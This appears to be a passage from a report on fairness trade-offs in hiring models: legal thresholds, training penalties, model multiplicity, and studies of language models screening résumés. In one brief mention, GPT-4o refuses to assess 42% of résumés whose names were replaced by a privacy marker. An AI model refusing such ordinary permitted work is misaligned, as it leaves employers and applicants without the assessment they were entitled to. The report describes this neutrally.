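**A legislature could set a minimum impact ratio and let employers choose among the methods that meet it.** A minimum ratio of 0.6 would allow only the interview on its own, while a minimum validity of 0.45 would allow only the combination with the test. In both cases whoever sets the minimum has chosen the method, and people will argue about the number instead. A minimum ratio of 0.8 would exclude both options, so the employer would have to look for a third. That could be useful, because on the revised estimates an interview combined with a conscientiousness questionnaire has a validity of about 0.44 and an impact ratio of about 0.80, both better than the interview alone. But small employers will often miss any such minimum ratio by chance, and an employer that reaches 0.8 has no reason to improve its ratio further.

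**Explicit weights with published reasons.** Dropping the test and using the interview alone costs roughly $540 per hire per year for each 0.1 gained on the ratio. Between these two options, an employer that values a gain of 0.1 at $800 should use the interview alone, and one that values it at $200 should keep the test. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to defend adding weighted measures together in this way. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so people can still disagree about them, but they will know what they are disagreeing about. The cost is also uncertain. If the validity of ability tests is 0.22 rather than 0.31, as the studies from this century suggest, dropping the test costs only about $600 per hire.

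Giving two groups' fairness measures equal weight doesn't necessarily mean that both groups sacrifice equally. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) tested different weights on health data, where health-care providers and public health officials preferred different measures. Raising the weight on the officials' measure from 0.1 to 0.9 improved it from 0.92 to 0.95 but lowered the providers' measure from 0.87 to 0.72, while accuracy barely changed. An employer should look at the results of each set of weights before it publishes any, and then explain what its choice sacrifices.

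The employer could ask a panel of managers, staff and recent applicants to choose between the two options. *I think this is fair* (2025) found that people without AI expertise can say which groups to protect, how to measure unfairness and how much of it to accept. But their priorities shifted as they worked, and the limits they set were strict but varied. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), which proposes a way to review and negotiate fairness measures, five participants justified a limit by saying there should be no differences at all, and only one by balancing fairness against accuracy. A panel asked for an acceptable ratio might well say 0.95, which neither option can achieve. It would be better for the panel to compare the options' expected results and to meet more than once. The employer would still choose the panel's members, which could determine the result.

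Applicants need a right to contest individual decisions under either option, because both will sometimes involve mistakes that an appeal can correct, such as a misread résumé or a badly scored interview. Appeals can't settle which option to use, because an applicant rejected after either set of weights was correctly applied would lose.

Applicants seem to value such rights for more than correcting errors. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to each make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems.

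| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A person decides, with AI's help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Appeals mattered about equally to people at every error rate. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, appeals should have mattered more when the system made more errors. Respect for the applicant is one possible explanation, but Wang and colleagues note that applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that often fails. The choices were also hypothetical, and review cost nothing. Still, an employer shouldn't expect applicants to give up the right to a review in exchange for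 a more accurate model.

The four approaches work best together. The law can exclude the worst options. The employer can then choose from the rest after hearing from a panel, publish its reasons and let individuals appeal. In the example, the interview alone seems the better choice for a job with good training where mistakes do little harm, provided the employer can afford to interview everyone.

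### What to write down

The employer should finish the specification before it sees any applicants. Here is what a call centre that chose the interview alone might write.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target variable | Supervisor's rating after 12 months on a standard form that includes helping colleagues |
| Fairness measure | Impact ratio, with the number of people in each group |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, combinations of the two, and age 40 or over |
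| Level of measurement | Each job separately, at every stage and from application to offer |
| Chosen balance | Expected validity 0.42 and Black–White impact ratio 0.71, instead of 0.48 and 0.40 |
| Reasons | New staff get six weeks' training, mistakes are easy to fix, and the company accepts a cost of about $1,700 per hire per year |
| Decision-maker | The head of HR, by name, after consulting a panel of staff and recent applicants |
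| Date of review | In 12 months, or sooner if the job, the applicants or the software changes |

The last item needs more than a date because, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, vendors keep updating parsers, retraining models and adjusting thresholds. A contract should require the vendor to announce such changes. Otherwise, the employer may unknowingly use a different balance from the one it approved.

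A written record carries some legal risk in the US, where an opposing lawyer could quote it as proof that the employer picked its weights for racial reasons. The employer should take legal advice on the wording and include the job-related reasons it actually relied on. Leaving the reasons out would make the choice harder to attack, but the employer would also have more trouble defending it, and the next head of HR could not tell whether anyone had chosen 0.71 deliberately.

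## Build the chosen balance into the model

An employer that combines a test with an interview can set the two weights by hand. A model that scores recorded interviews may have thousands of features, too many for anyone to weight individually, so the developer has to build in the chosen balance another way. *FairRF* (2026) sorts methods for doing this by whether they change the training data, the training process or the finished model's output, and notes that making a model fairer generally makes its predictions less accurate.

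Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 328 articles on such methods in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* and asked which ones an employer could use. Computer scientists designed many of the methods for decisions in general, and some require data on each applicant's group when scoring them, which is probably illegal in hiring. Hickman and colleagues think US employers may use group data while building a model, although no court has ruled on this.

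### Before training

A developer usually starts by deleting sex, race and age from the data, as the law effectively requires, but this doesn't necessarily make outcomes equal. Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past employees, and the only other feature in them is whether each person had taken a career break.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 600 people, 70% succeeded | 50 people, 60% succeeded |
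| Career break | 200 people, 30% succeeded | 150 people, 60% succeeded |

Without the group label, the model learns that 69% of people with no break succeeded, compared with 43% of people with one. If it passes everyone with at least a 50% chance of success, it will reject everyone who took a break. It will pass 75% of group A and 25% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.33.

The model will also be less accurate for B, with 45% of its predictions right compared with 70% for A. A career break is a bad sign only in A, but most of the data come from A, so the model applies A's pattern to everyone. A model that used group membership would pass everyone in B and be right about 60% of them. That model would be illegal, and its selection rates would still be unequal, at 75% for A and 100% for B.

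A developer can find this problem by comparing the model's accuracy across groups, if the smaller group has enough people with performance records. The best remedy is a better feature, such as a test of current skills, which could recover the lost accuracy without using anyone's group membership.

**Removing proxies.** The developer can also delete features that reveal group membership. Some provide no other information. If managers rate men lower, for example, the phrase "my husband" may help a model predict ratings only because it suggests that the speaker is a woman. Other features also provide information about the work, so deleting them makes the model less accurate.

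Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a similar idea on census records, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for being hired. He set sex, race and an age indicator to the same values for everyone and corrected the decisions that changed. The impact ratio rose substantially but didn't reach parity, because education, working hours and type of employment also carried information about people's groups.

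*New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest test on hiring data. The researchers used recorded interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation. The organisation later rated 13,518 of them on their quality as teachers. Software transcribed the answers and turned them into 16,285 features, most of which showed whether an applicant had used a particular word. The researchers trained models on a random 70% of applicants and tested them on the rest.

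Their method of removing features works like this:

1. Train the model on all the features.
2. For each feature, divide its contribution to the differences between groups' scores by its contribution to the model's predictions.
3. Delete the 100 features with the highest results, retrain the model and repeat.

The original model had a validity of 0.556 and a Black–White gap of 0.62 standard deviations. Removing 1,000 features reduced these to 0.509 and 0.34. Removing 4,000, about a quarter of the total, almost eliminated the gap (0.07) but reduced validity to 0.418. Because the method removes features that differ between groups, it can delete some that help predict performance. This lowers validity on the test data, so a developer should check validity after every round instead of removing a long list of suspicious words at once.

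**Reweighting the data.** In the career break example, the developer could count every person in B four times, so that both groups carry equal weight. The model would then estimate that people with a break have a 53% chance of success, and pass them. Accuracy would rise from 45% to 60% in B and fall from 70% to 60% in A. (With only one feature, the model would now pass everybody and be useless as a screen. A real model would have other features to tell people apart.)

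Reweighting helps most when the features mean different things in different groups, but it can do little about a gap that comes from the features themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, tried a stronger version with 2,501 applicants for jobs in a US service industry. They added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants to the training data until every group appeared to have passed the company's screening at the same rate, then trained models to predict the screening decisions.

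Impact ratios improved only slightly for the most accurate type of model, which used questionnaires and interview transcripts. With half of all applicants passing, its Black–White ratio rose from 0.715 to 0.747 and its Hispanic–White ratio from 0.611 to 0.649, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. Also making the groups the same size typically added only about 0.01 to the ratios. Artificial applicants worked about as well as copies of real ones.

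Accuracy here means agreement with the company's own screening decisions, which had a Black–White ratio of 0.77, so the small loss of accuracy may not be a loss of validity. But balancing the training data probably won't balance the outcomes. Developers can check by calculating the impact ratio on applicants who weren't in the training data.

Developers should be careful with ready-made methods for adjusting features. Many rescale each group's data separately, for example by giving men and women the same average on every feature. Hickman and colleagues found that such methods can reduce group differences without much loss of validity, but the model needs each applicant's group as an input to apply the right scale.

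### During training

A model normally learns by finding the weights that make its prediction errors as small as possible. The developer can add a second goal:

total cost = prediction loss + β × disparity

Prediction loss measures how far the predictions are from people's actual ratings, and disparity measures how far apart the groups' scores are. β, the penalty weight, has the same role as λ in the shortlist formula. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 100 and a disparity of 4, and another has a loss of 105 and a disparity of 1. With β at 1, the totals are 104 and 106, so training favours the first set. With β at 2, they are 108 and 107, so training favours the second. Raising β makes the groups' scores more similar but increases prediction errors.

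Rottman and colleagues' formula defines disparity as the squared difference between each group's average score and the overall average, added up over sex, ethnicity and age. It also includes a standard term that keeps weights small, so that the model doesn't memorise quirks of the training data. The model uses group data only in training. The table shows the results on the test data. The impact ratios are calculated assuming bell-shaped score distributions and a 20% pass rate for White applicants.

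| Penalty weight (β) | Validity | Black–White d | Impact ratio | Overprediction for Black teachers (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

Setting β to 3 raises the ratio above 0.8 and reduces validity by 10%. That loss is worth about $1,500 per hire per year under the earlier assumptions. Raising β above 10 changes almost nothing. Removing 3,000 features produced the same Black–White gap but left validity at only 0.443. The penalty does better because it can reduce a feature's weight without deleting it.

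These are good results, but they need repeating elsewhere. All the researchers worked for HireVue, the interview vendor. The test applicants were new to the model but came from the same organisation and the same set of applications. Hickman and colleagues consider a test on later applicants the most rigorous kind, because it resembles how an employer will use the model. A validity of 0.556 is surprisingly high when structured interviews average 0.42 even after correction. Software assigned each applicant to a group based on their name and a video still, with a reported accuracy of 87% for ethnicity, so the true gaps between groups were probably somewhat larger.

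The last column of the table shows how the penalty changes predictions. White teachers' ratings were 0.44 standard deviations higher than Black teachers' on average. A heavily penalised model gives the two groups almost the same scores, so it predicts higher ratings for Black teachers than they received. That model is biased by Cleary's rule. But if the raters were prejudiced, the ratings are wrong and the penalty may be correcting them. Rottman and colleagues raise this possibility, but their data can't show whether it is true. An employer that hasn't investigated its ratings won't know whether the penalty removes bias or adds it.

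### How a penalised model can guess who belongs to a group

A penalised model has another problem, which selection rates can't reveal. Once it is in use, it doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it can only help a group by rewarding features that members tend to have. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible trade between performance and impact ratio comes from ranking applicants by

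expected performance + λ × P(applicant belongs to the minority group)

where both terms are estimates from the applicant's features. This resembles the bonus for a minority hire that Darlington wanted employers to state, except that each applicant gets a share of it according to how much they resemble the group. Suppose λ is 0.5 standard deviations. A Black applicant whose answers suggest an 80% chance that she is Black gets a bonus of 0.40. Another, whose answers suggest a 10% chance, gets 0.05 and may lose her place to someone with a larger bonus.

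If ratings are lower in the minority group, its strongest candidates are often those whose data most resemble the majority's. In simulations where employers hired 30% of applicants, requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.7 excluded more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have hired. Validity fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7. This loss was much larger than in the teaching data, perhaps because the simulated model used only five selection methods instead of thousands of features.

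The results for teachers include a small example of this. One feature slightly lowered people's scores in the original model. Because it was more common among lower-scoring groups, it raised scores at a β of 0.3 and raised them about three times as much at a β of 10. An opposing lawyer could call such a feature a stand-in for race.

A developer can look for both problems by scoring the same applicants with and without the penalty. If many minority applicants pass without the penalty but fail with it, or if features unrelated to the job gain weight when it is applied, the penalty is probably too high. A sensible next step would be to lower β and look for better features.

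### After training

The last place to intervene is between the model's score and the decision. This is convenient for an employer that bought its model from a vendor and can't retrain it.

| Change | What it achieves | Cost in validity | How failure shows | US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cut-off | More equal pass rates at this stage | The score screens out fewer weak candidates | The gap reappears at the next stage | Usually lawful |
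| Treat a band of scores as ties, broken by lot | Little, and not reliably | Ignores real differences within the band | The impact ratio barely moves | Probably lawful |
| Reverse borderline decisions by group | A chosen impact ratio | Replaces stronger candidates with slightly weaker ones | Borderline hires from one group do worse | Unlawful |
| Set a separate cut-off for each group | Equal selection rates, or equal chances for able applicants | Grows with the difference between cut-offs | A smaller share of one group's hires succeed | Unlawful |

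With the original teaching model, an employer would have to lower the common cut-off until about 87% of White applicants passed to reach a ratio of 0.8.

Score bands may do little to increase the hiring of Black applicants unless the employer chooses by race within the band. Suppose 15 applicants for 20 jobs score above the band, and 20 people within it, four of them Black, compete for the other five jobs. Drawing lots would give Black applicants one of the five on average, which is about what exact scores might have given them. Preferring Black applicants within the band would give them four, but that means choosing by race. Hickman and colleagues conclude that adjustments after training are unlikely to be both useful and legal in hiring, and cite earlier reviews that found such adjustments harm validity more than changes made before or during training.

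One advantage of separate cut-offs over a penalised model is that they give every member of a group the same help, including strong candidates whom a penalised model misclassifies as members of the majority. The ban on adjusting scores therefore pushes employers towards a method that distributes its help less accurately. People who object to any use of race in an individual decision may still consider the ban worthwhile.

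*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) finds that existing methods often help the disadvantaged group while significantly harming the other. It proposes changing only the disadvantaged group's predictions. This could work when an organisation can give something to everyone who qualifies. But when the number of jobs is fixed, each extra person hired from one group takes a place from someone else. The method also requires knowing who belongs to which group.

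### Search for an equally accurate model with less impact

Sometimes a developer can improve the impact ratio with almost no loss of accuracy, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them able. Two models each reject 20 able people in total and make no other mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. The first rejects 4 able people in A and 16 in B, for an impact ratio of 34/46, or 0.74. The second rejects 10 able people in each group, for a ratio of 1.

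Researchers call this "model multiplicity" and the second model a "less discriminatory algorithm". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than its first one and about as accurate. There is less room for this as a model approaches the best accuracy its data allow, but few hiring models are likely to be that close.

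A developer trains many versions with different settings, features or random starting points, keeps those with nearly the best validity, and chooses the one with the least disparity. A light penalty is a more direct way to find such a model. In the teaching data, a β of 0.3 lowered validity by 0.013, a drop that wasn't statistically significant, and raised the calculated impact ratio from 0.36 to 0.52. A rejected applicant could argue that the two models were "substantially equally valid" and that the employer should have used the penalized one.

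The model that looks best in the search may owe part of its result to luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.70, and chance moves each measured ratio by about 0.05. If these errors are independent, the best model will appear to have a ratio of about 0.83. The exaggeration is usually smaller when all the models are tested on the same applicants, because the errors are similar. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model again on people whose data was not used to train or choose it.

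A court can't easily make that check. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that accuracy is hard to measure on real applicants, since nobody knows how the rejected ones would have performed. A court might therefore use the developer's old data to measure accuracy and the real applicants to measure disparity. But if no two applicants are identical, somebody can always construct a rule that looks perfect on both measures and is useless for hiring. For example, the rule could select exactly the people in the old data who did well, plus every real applicant.

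Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory algorithm. Courts also have to ask whether the alternative is reasonable and would probably work on future applicants. One sign that it would is how simple it is compared with the original, because simpler models tend to hold up better on new data. This seems right, though it gives employers and applicants another point to dispute.

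They also prove that the search is intractable in general, meaning no known method can efficiently solve every case. This gives an employer little excuse not to search, because it only has to find a better model, not the best one. In their experiments, randomly generating alternative models sometimes lowered disparity on new data without reducing accuracy.

An employer still needs to know when it may stop training models. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes continuing for as long as the expected reduction in disparity justifies training more. If models' true ratios average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 10 will be about 0.63, the best of 100 about 0.65 and the best of 1,000 about 0.665. The last 900 models raise the best ratio by only about 0.015, and many employers could reasonably stop before training them.

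The employer should write down its rule for choosing a model before the search begins, for example "choose the model with the smallest gap among those within 0.01 of the best validity". Hickman and colleagues warn that an employer may be liable if it considered a model with less adverse impact and rejected it. The records of a search may contain dozens of such models, and without a rule set in advance the employer will struggle to explain why it rejected each one.

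## Test language models that read applications

An employer can screen applications without training its own model. It can give a general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, a job posting, a résumé and an instruction in ordinary English, and ask for a yes or no, a score or a ranking. This is cheap and quick to set up, but the employer has no penalty weight to adjust and hasn't chosen a target variable. If the instruction doesn't mention career breaks, the employer can only find out how the model treats them by testing it.

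### Where the unwritten preferences come from

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, including writing about jobs and the people who do them. In post-training, the developer uses example answers and ratings of answers to make the model follow instructions and behave acceptably. Either stage can affect how the model judges applicants, even if none of the training material is about hiring.

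*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 US occupations. The profiles stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. When candidates were otherwise identical, post-trained models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. The researchers also tested ten of the models as they were before post-training. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large.

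Before post-training, neither group membership nor qualifications had much effect on the models' choices. Post-training made the effect of qualifications roughly three to five times as large, so part of the growth in the group effects came from the models starting to respond to what was in the profile, rather than from learning to favour some groups. This could account for all of the growth in the disability penalty, but probably not all of the growth in the other two effects.

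Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose training data is fully public. In the safety data, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% rarer than similar content about gender and 40% rarer than similar content about race. This gap fits the pattern of results, but it is a correlation in one model family. If the gap is the cause, a developer choosing examples of polite conversation also affected who gets an interview.

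### The same résumé under different names

The standard test for such preferences uses paired résumés. Researchers create two applications that differ only in the name, which suggests a different race or sex, and compare the decisions. They first used the method on human employers. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

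In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this design with 14 language models. They took 6,006 entry-level US job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. They instructed each model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

Only pairs that receive different answers show a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, so its acceptance rate across all pairs was 2.12 percentage points higher for White names.

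None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results were weak enough that they could have occurred by chance among so many tests. The table shows five of the 14 models. A positive number means the model favoured White applicants or men.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
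| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The largest gaps among newer models were 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. However, their study includes only one older model, so the evidence about newer models is much stronger than the evidence that they differ from older ones in general.

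An employer also can't judge how serious the problem is from a gap in percentage points. If a model passes 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94. If it passes 5% and 2%, the gap is still three points but the ratio is 0.40.

The newest of the 14 models in this test date from April 2026, and the leading models of December 2026 are all more recent. Several are small, cheap versions, though an employer with thousands of applications might well choose one of these. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models, and an employer that leaves it on could get different results.

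### Why studies disagree

The result can depend on what researchers ask the model. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked three questions of models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and most also rated women as better qualified. But most models offered women less money, with an overall gap of under three cents on the dollar, which a test of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

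Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found higher salary estimates for men in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five models, most of them older. The estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the versions also described men and women differently, such as calling a man "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers swapped names and descriptions separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The researchers had chosen stereotyped descriptions, so the gap for real applicants could be smaller.

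The same model can appear biased in opposite directions in different tests. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested. This is another reason to doubt that older models generally favoured men.

Some results differ because researchers tested different kinds of software. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which embedding models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. These models convert a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. They don't answer questions about whom to hire, and the post-training that shapes a chatbot's answers may affect them much less.

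Results also vary by country. Hoffstedde and colleagues rewrote 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the women higher by an average of 0.16 points out of 10. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for Singapore, found an advantage for men with Chinese or Caucasian associations over women with Malay or Indian ones. Because these résumés had no names, the models inferred ethnicity mainly from languages and sex from hobbies.

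An average can also hide large differences between individuals. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found no significant overall effect of caste-associated surnames in India, but in one case a DeepSeek model scored a surgeon's résumé at 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. Other cases went the opposite way. The researchers chose these examples afterwards, and the differences may reflect instability more than prejudice. Either way, an applicant who loses 40 points because of a surname has a fair complaint.

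In the US, recent chat models probably either slightly favour women and Black applicants in yes-or-no decisions or show no clear preference. Disabled applicants seem to fare worse, though researchers have studied this less. These findings may not apply to an employer's own set-up, so it needs to test the exact model, instruction and form of output it plans to use on its own job postings.

Even a perfect score on the paired test doesn't guarantee similar selection rates. A model that marks everyone down for career breaks can pass and still reject more women, so an employer also needs impact ratios from real applicants. *PopResume* makes the related point that swapping demographic details disrupts how they normally relate to the rest of a résumé.

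### Whether the model picks the better applicant

Suppose a model always chooses the second of two résumés. Changing the names never changes its choice, so a paired-résumé test would show no bias. But the model would pick the better applicant only half the time.

Real models have a milder form of this problem. Roy and colleagues tested four recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on pairs of résumés shown in both orders. All four picked the stronger applicant more often when that person came second. Two, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked the stronger applicant less than half the time when that person came first.

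Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on whether they could recognise the better-qualified applicant. The method works like this:

1. Take a real job description and list its required and preferred qualifications.
2. Have a language model write a résumé that meets exactly the required ones.
3. Make a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger version by adding preferred ones.
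4. Ask the model under test to choose between two versions, allowing it to decline if they seem equal.

The researchers had Claude and Gemini each write a set of résumés, in case a model did better on its own writing. The ranges below cover both sets.

| Model | Correct when one qualification differs | Correct when three differ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
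| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most models' errors were failures to choose, which are much less harmful than choosing the weaker applicant if a person then looks at both. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, picking the weaker applicant in 65% of its errors. Larger and newer models generally did better, and the newest ones tested date from 2025, so the current leading models may well do better still.

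Treating names equally and choosing well are separate abilities. Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant racial gap in the test by Gao and colleagues, yet it had the worst record in the table at choosing between applicants who differed in only one qualification. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best record, but when the researchers made it choose between equally qualified applicants, it selected some groups more often than others. White men generally had the lowest selection rates in these forced choices, but GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

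These percentages measure how well a model detects qualifications that the employer listed. They aren't validity in the usual sense, because nobody measured how the applicants would perform at work. If the employer lists years of experience, which barely predict performance, a model could detect every extra year and still do little to improve hiring. The employer would need a conventional validation study to find out whether the model helps. The test résumés were also tidier than real ones, and accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit.

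Accuracy also depends on whether the model is asked for a score or a decision. Roy and colleagues found that scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. For one software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72 to 60, but the model still passed the applicant every time when asked for a yes or no. But scores aren't comparable across models. The cut-off that best matched each model's own pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer that changes models and keeps its old cut-off could unintentionally reject far more people.

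The way a résumé is presented can change a language model's decision even when the qualifications stay the same. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that models better at ranking applicants by competence weren't necessarily better at ignoring presentation. With simple keyword matching, decisions changed in only 4% to 5% of cases, but a method can be consistent because it ignores most of the résumé. An employer can test for sensitivity to presentation by rewording some résumés and reversing the order of others, then counting how many decisions change.

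### Correcting the model

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In simple tests, all the models had gaps between groups close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, gaps in interview rates rose as high as 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Mistral Small's racial gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11 when the employer was Meta. Removing the careers page's mentions of diversity from the prompts for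 three leading commercial models made little difference, although those mentions had seemed a likely cause.

Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer could therefore test its system, find no bias, then tighten the criteria in a busy month and unknowingly introduce bias.

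Reading the model's explanations wouldn't reveal the problem. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also found that an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference overall. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap in their Japanese résumés. Name removal had an odd side effect, as GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés that had a privacy marker in place of the name. It also can't remove every clue. When Karvonen and Marks left out names but added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black. (Morehouse is also on Derek Mobley's résumé, but these results don't show how Workday's tools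 treat it.)

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about White and Black people, and the difference gave them a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. While the model read each résumé, they then applied this formula:

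v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

In this formula, v is the original list of numbers and v′ is the edited one. The vector u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v·u measures how far along it the applicant's résumé falls. The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Suppose texts about White people average 4 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 2. The edit puts every applicant at 3 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

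In four open-weight models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point. It worked both when the company details were included and when the only clue was a college. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

This is the most promising correction so far, but the employer or its vendor needs access to the model's internals, which renting a commercial model over the internet doesn't provide. The test covered only Black and White applicants and men and women, so it doesn't show whether the edit reduces the disability penalty. It also didn't measure whether the edited models still picked the better-qualified applicant. Because the edit is meant to make the model treat identical résumés alike, an employer can't use it to choose a particular impact ratio.

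*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) suggests why an employer might want to look inside a model even when its decisions seem fair. It found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, although the models' internal representations of the groups differed. Such a difference might never affect a decision, or a new instruction might cause it to.

### Whether human reviewers correct the model

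Many employers rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such review works. They recruited 528 people online and had them choose three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men, two White and two from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unqualified. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to look like an AI system's output. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

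| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that participants picked more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted severely biased ones only a little. Hiring experience made no significant difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor quality often changed their choices. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

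The four main candidates were equally good, so people could follow the software's recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. The result therefore doesn't show that they would accept a worse candidate because software recommended one. But a small bias in a model matters most in close decisions like these. A reviewer also can't tell from one shortlist whether the software favours White candidates 74% of the time or 50%, because that only shows up across many decisions.

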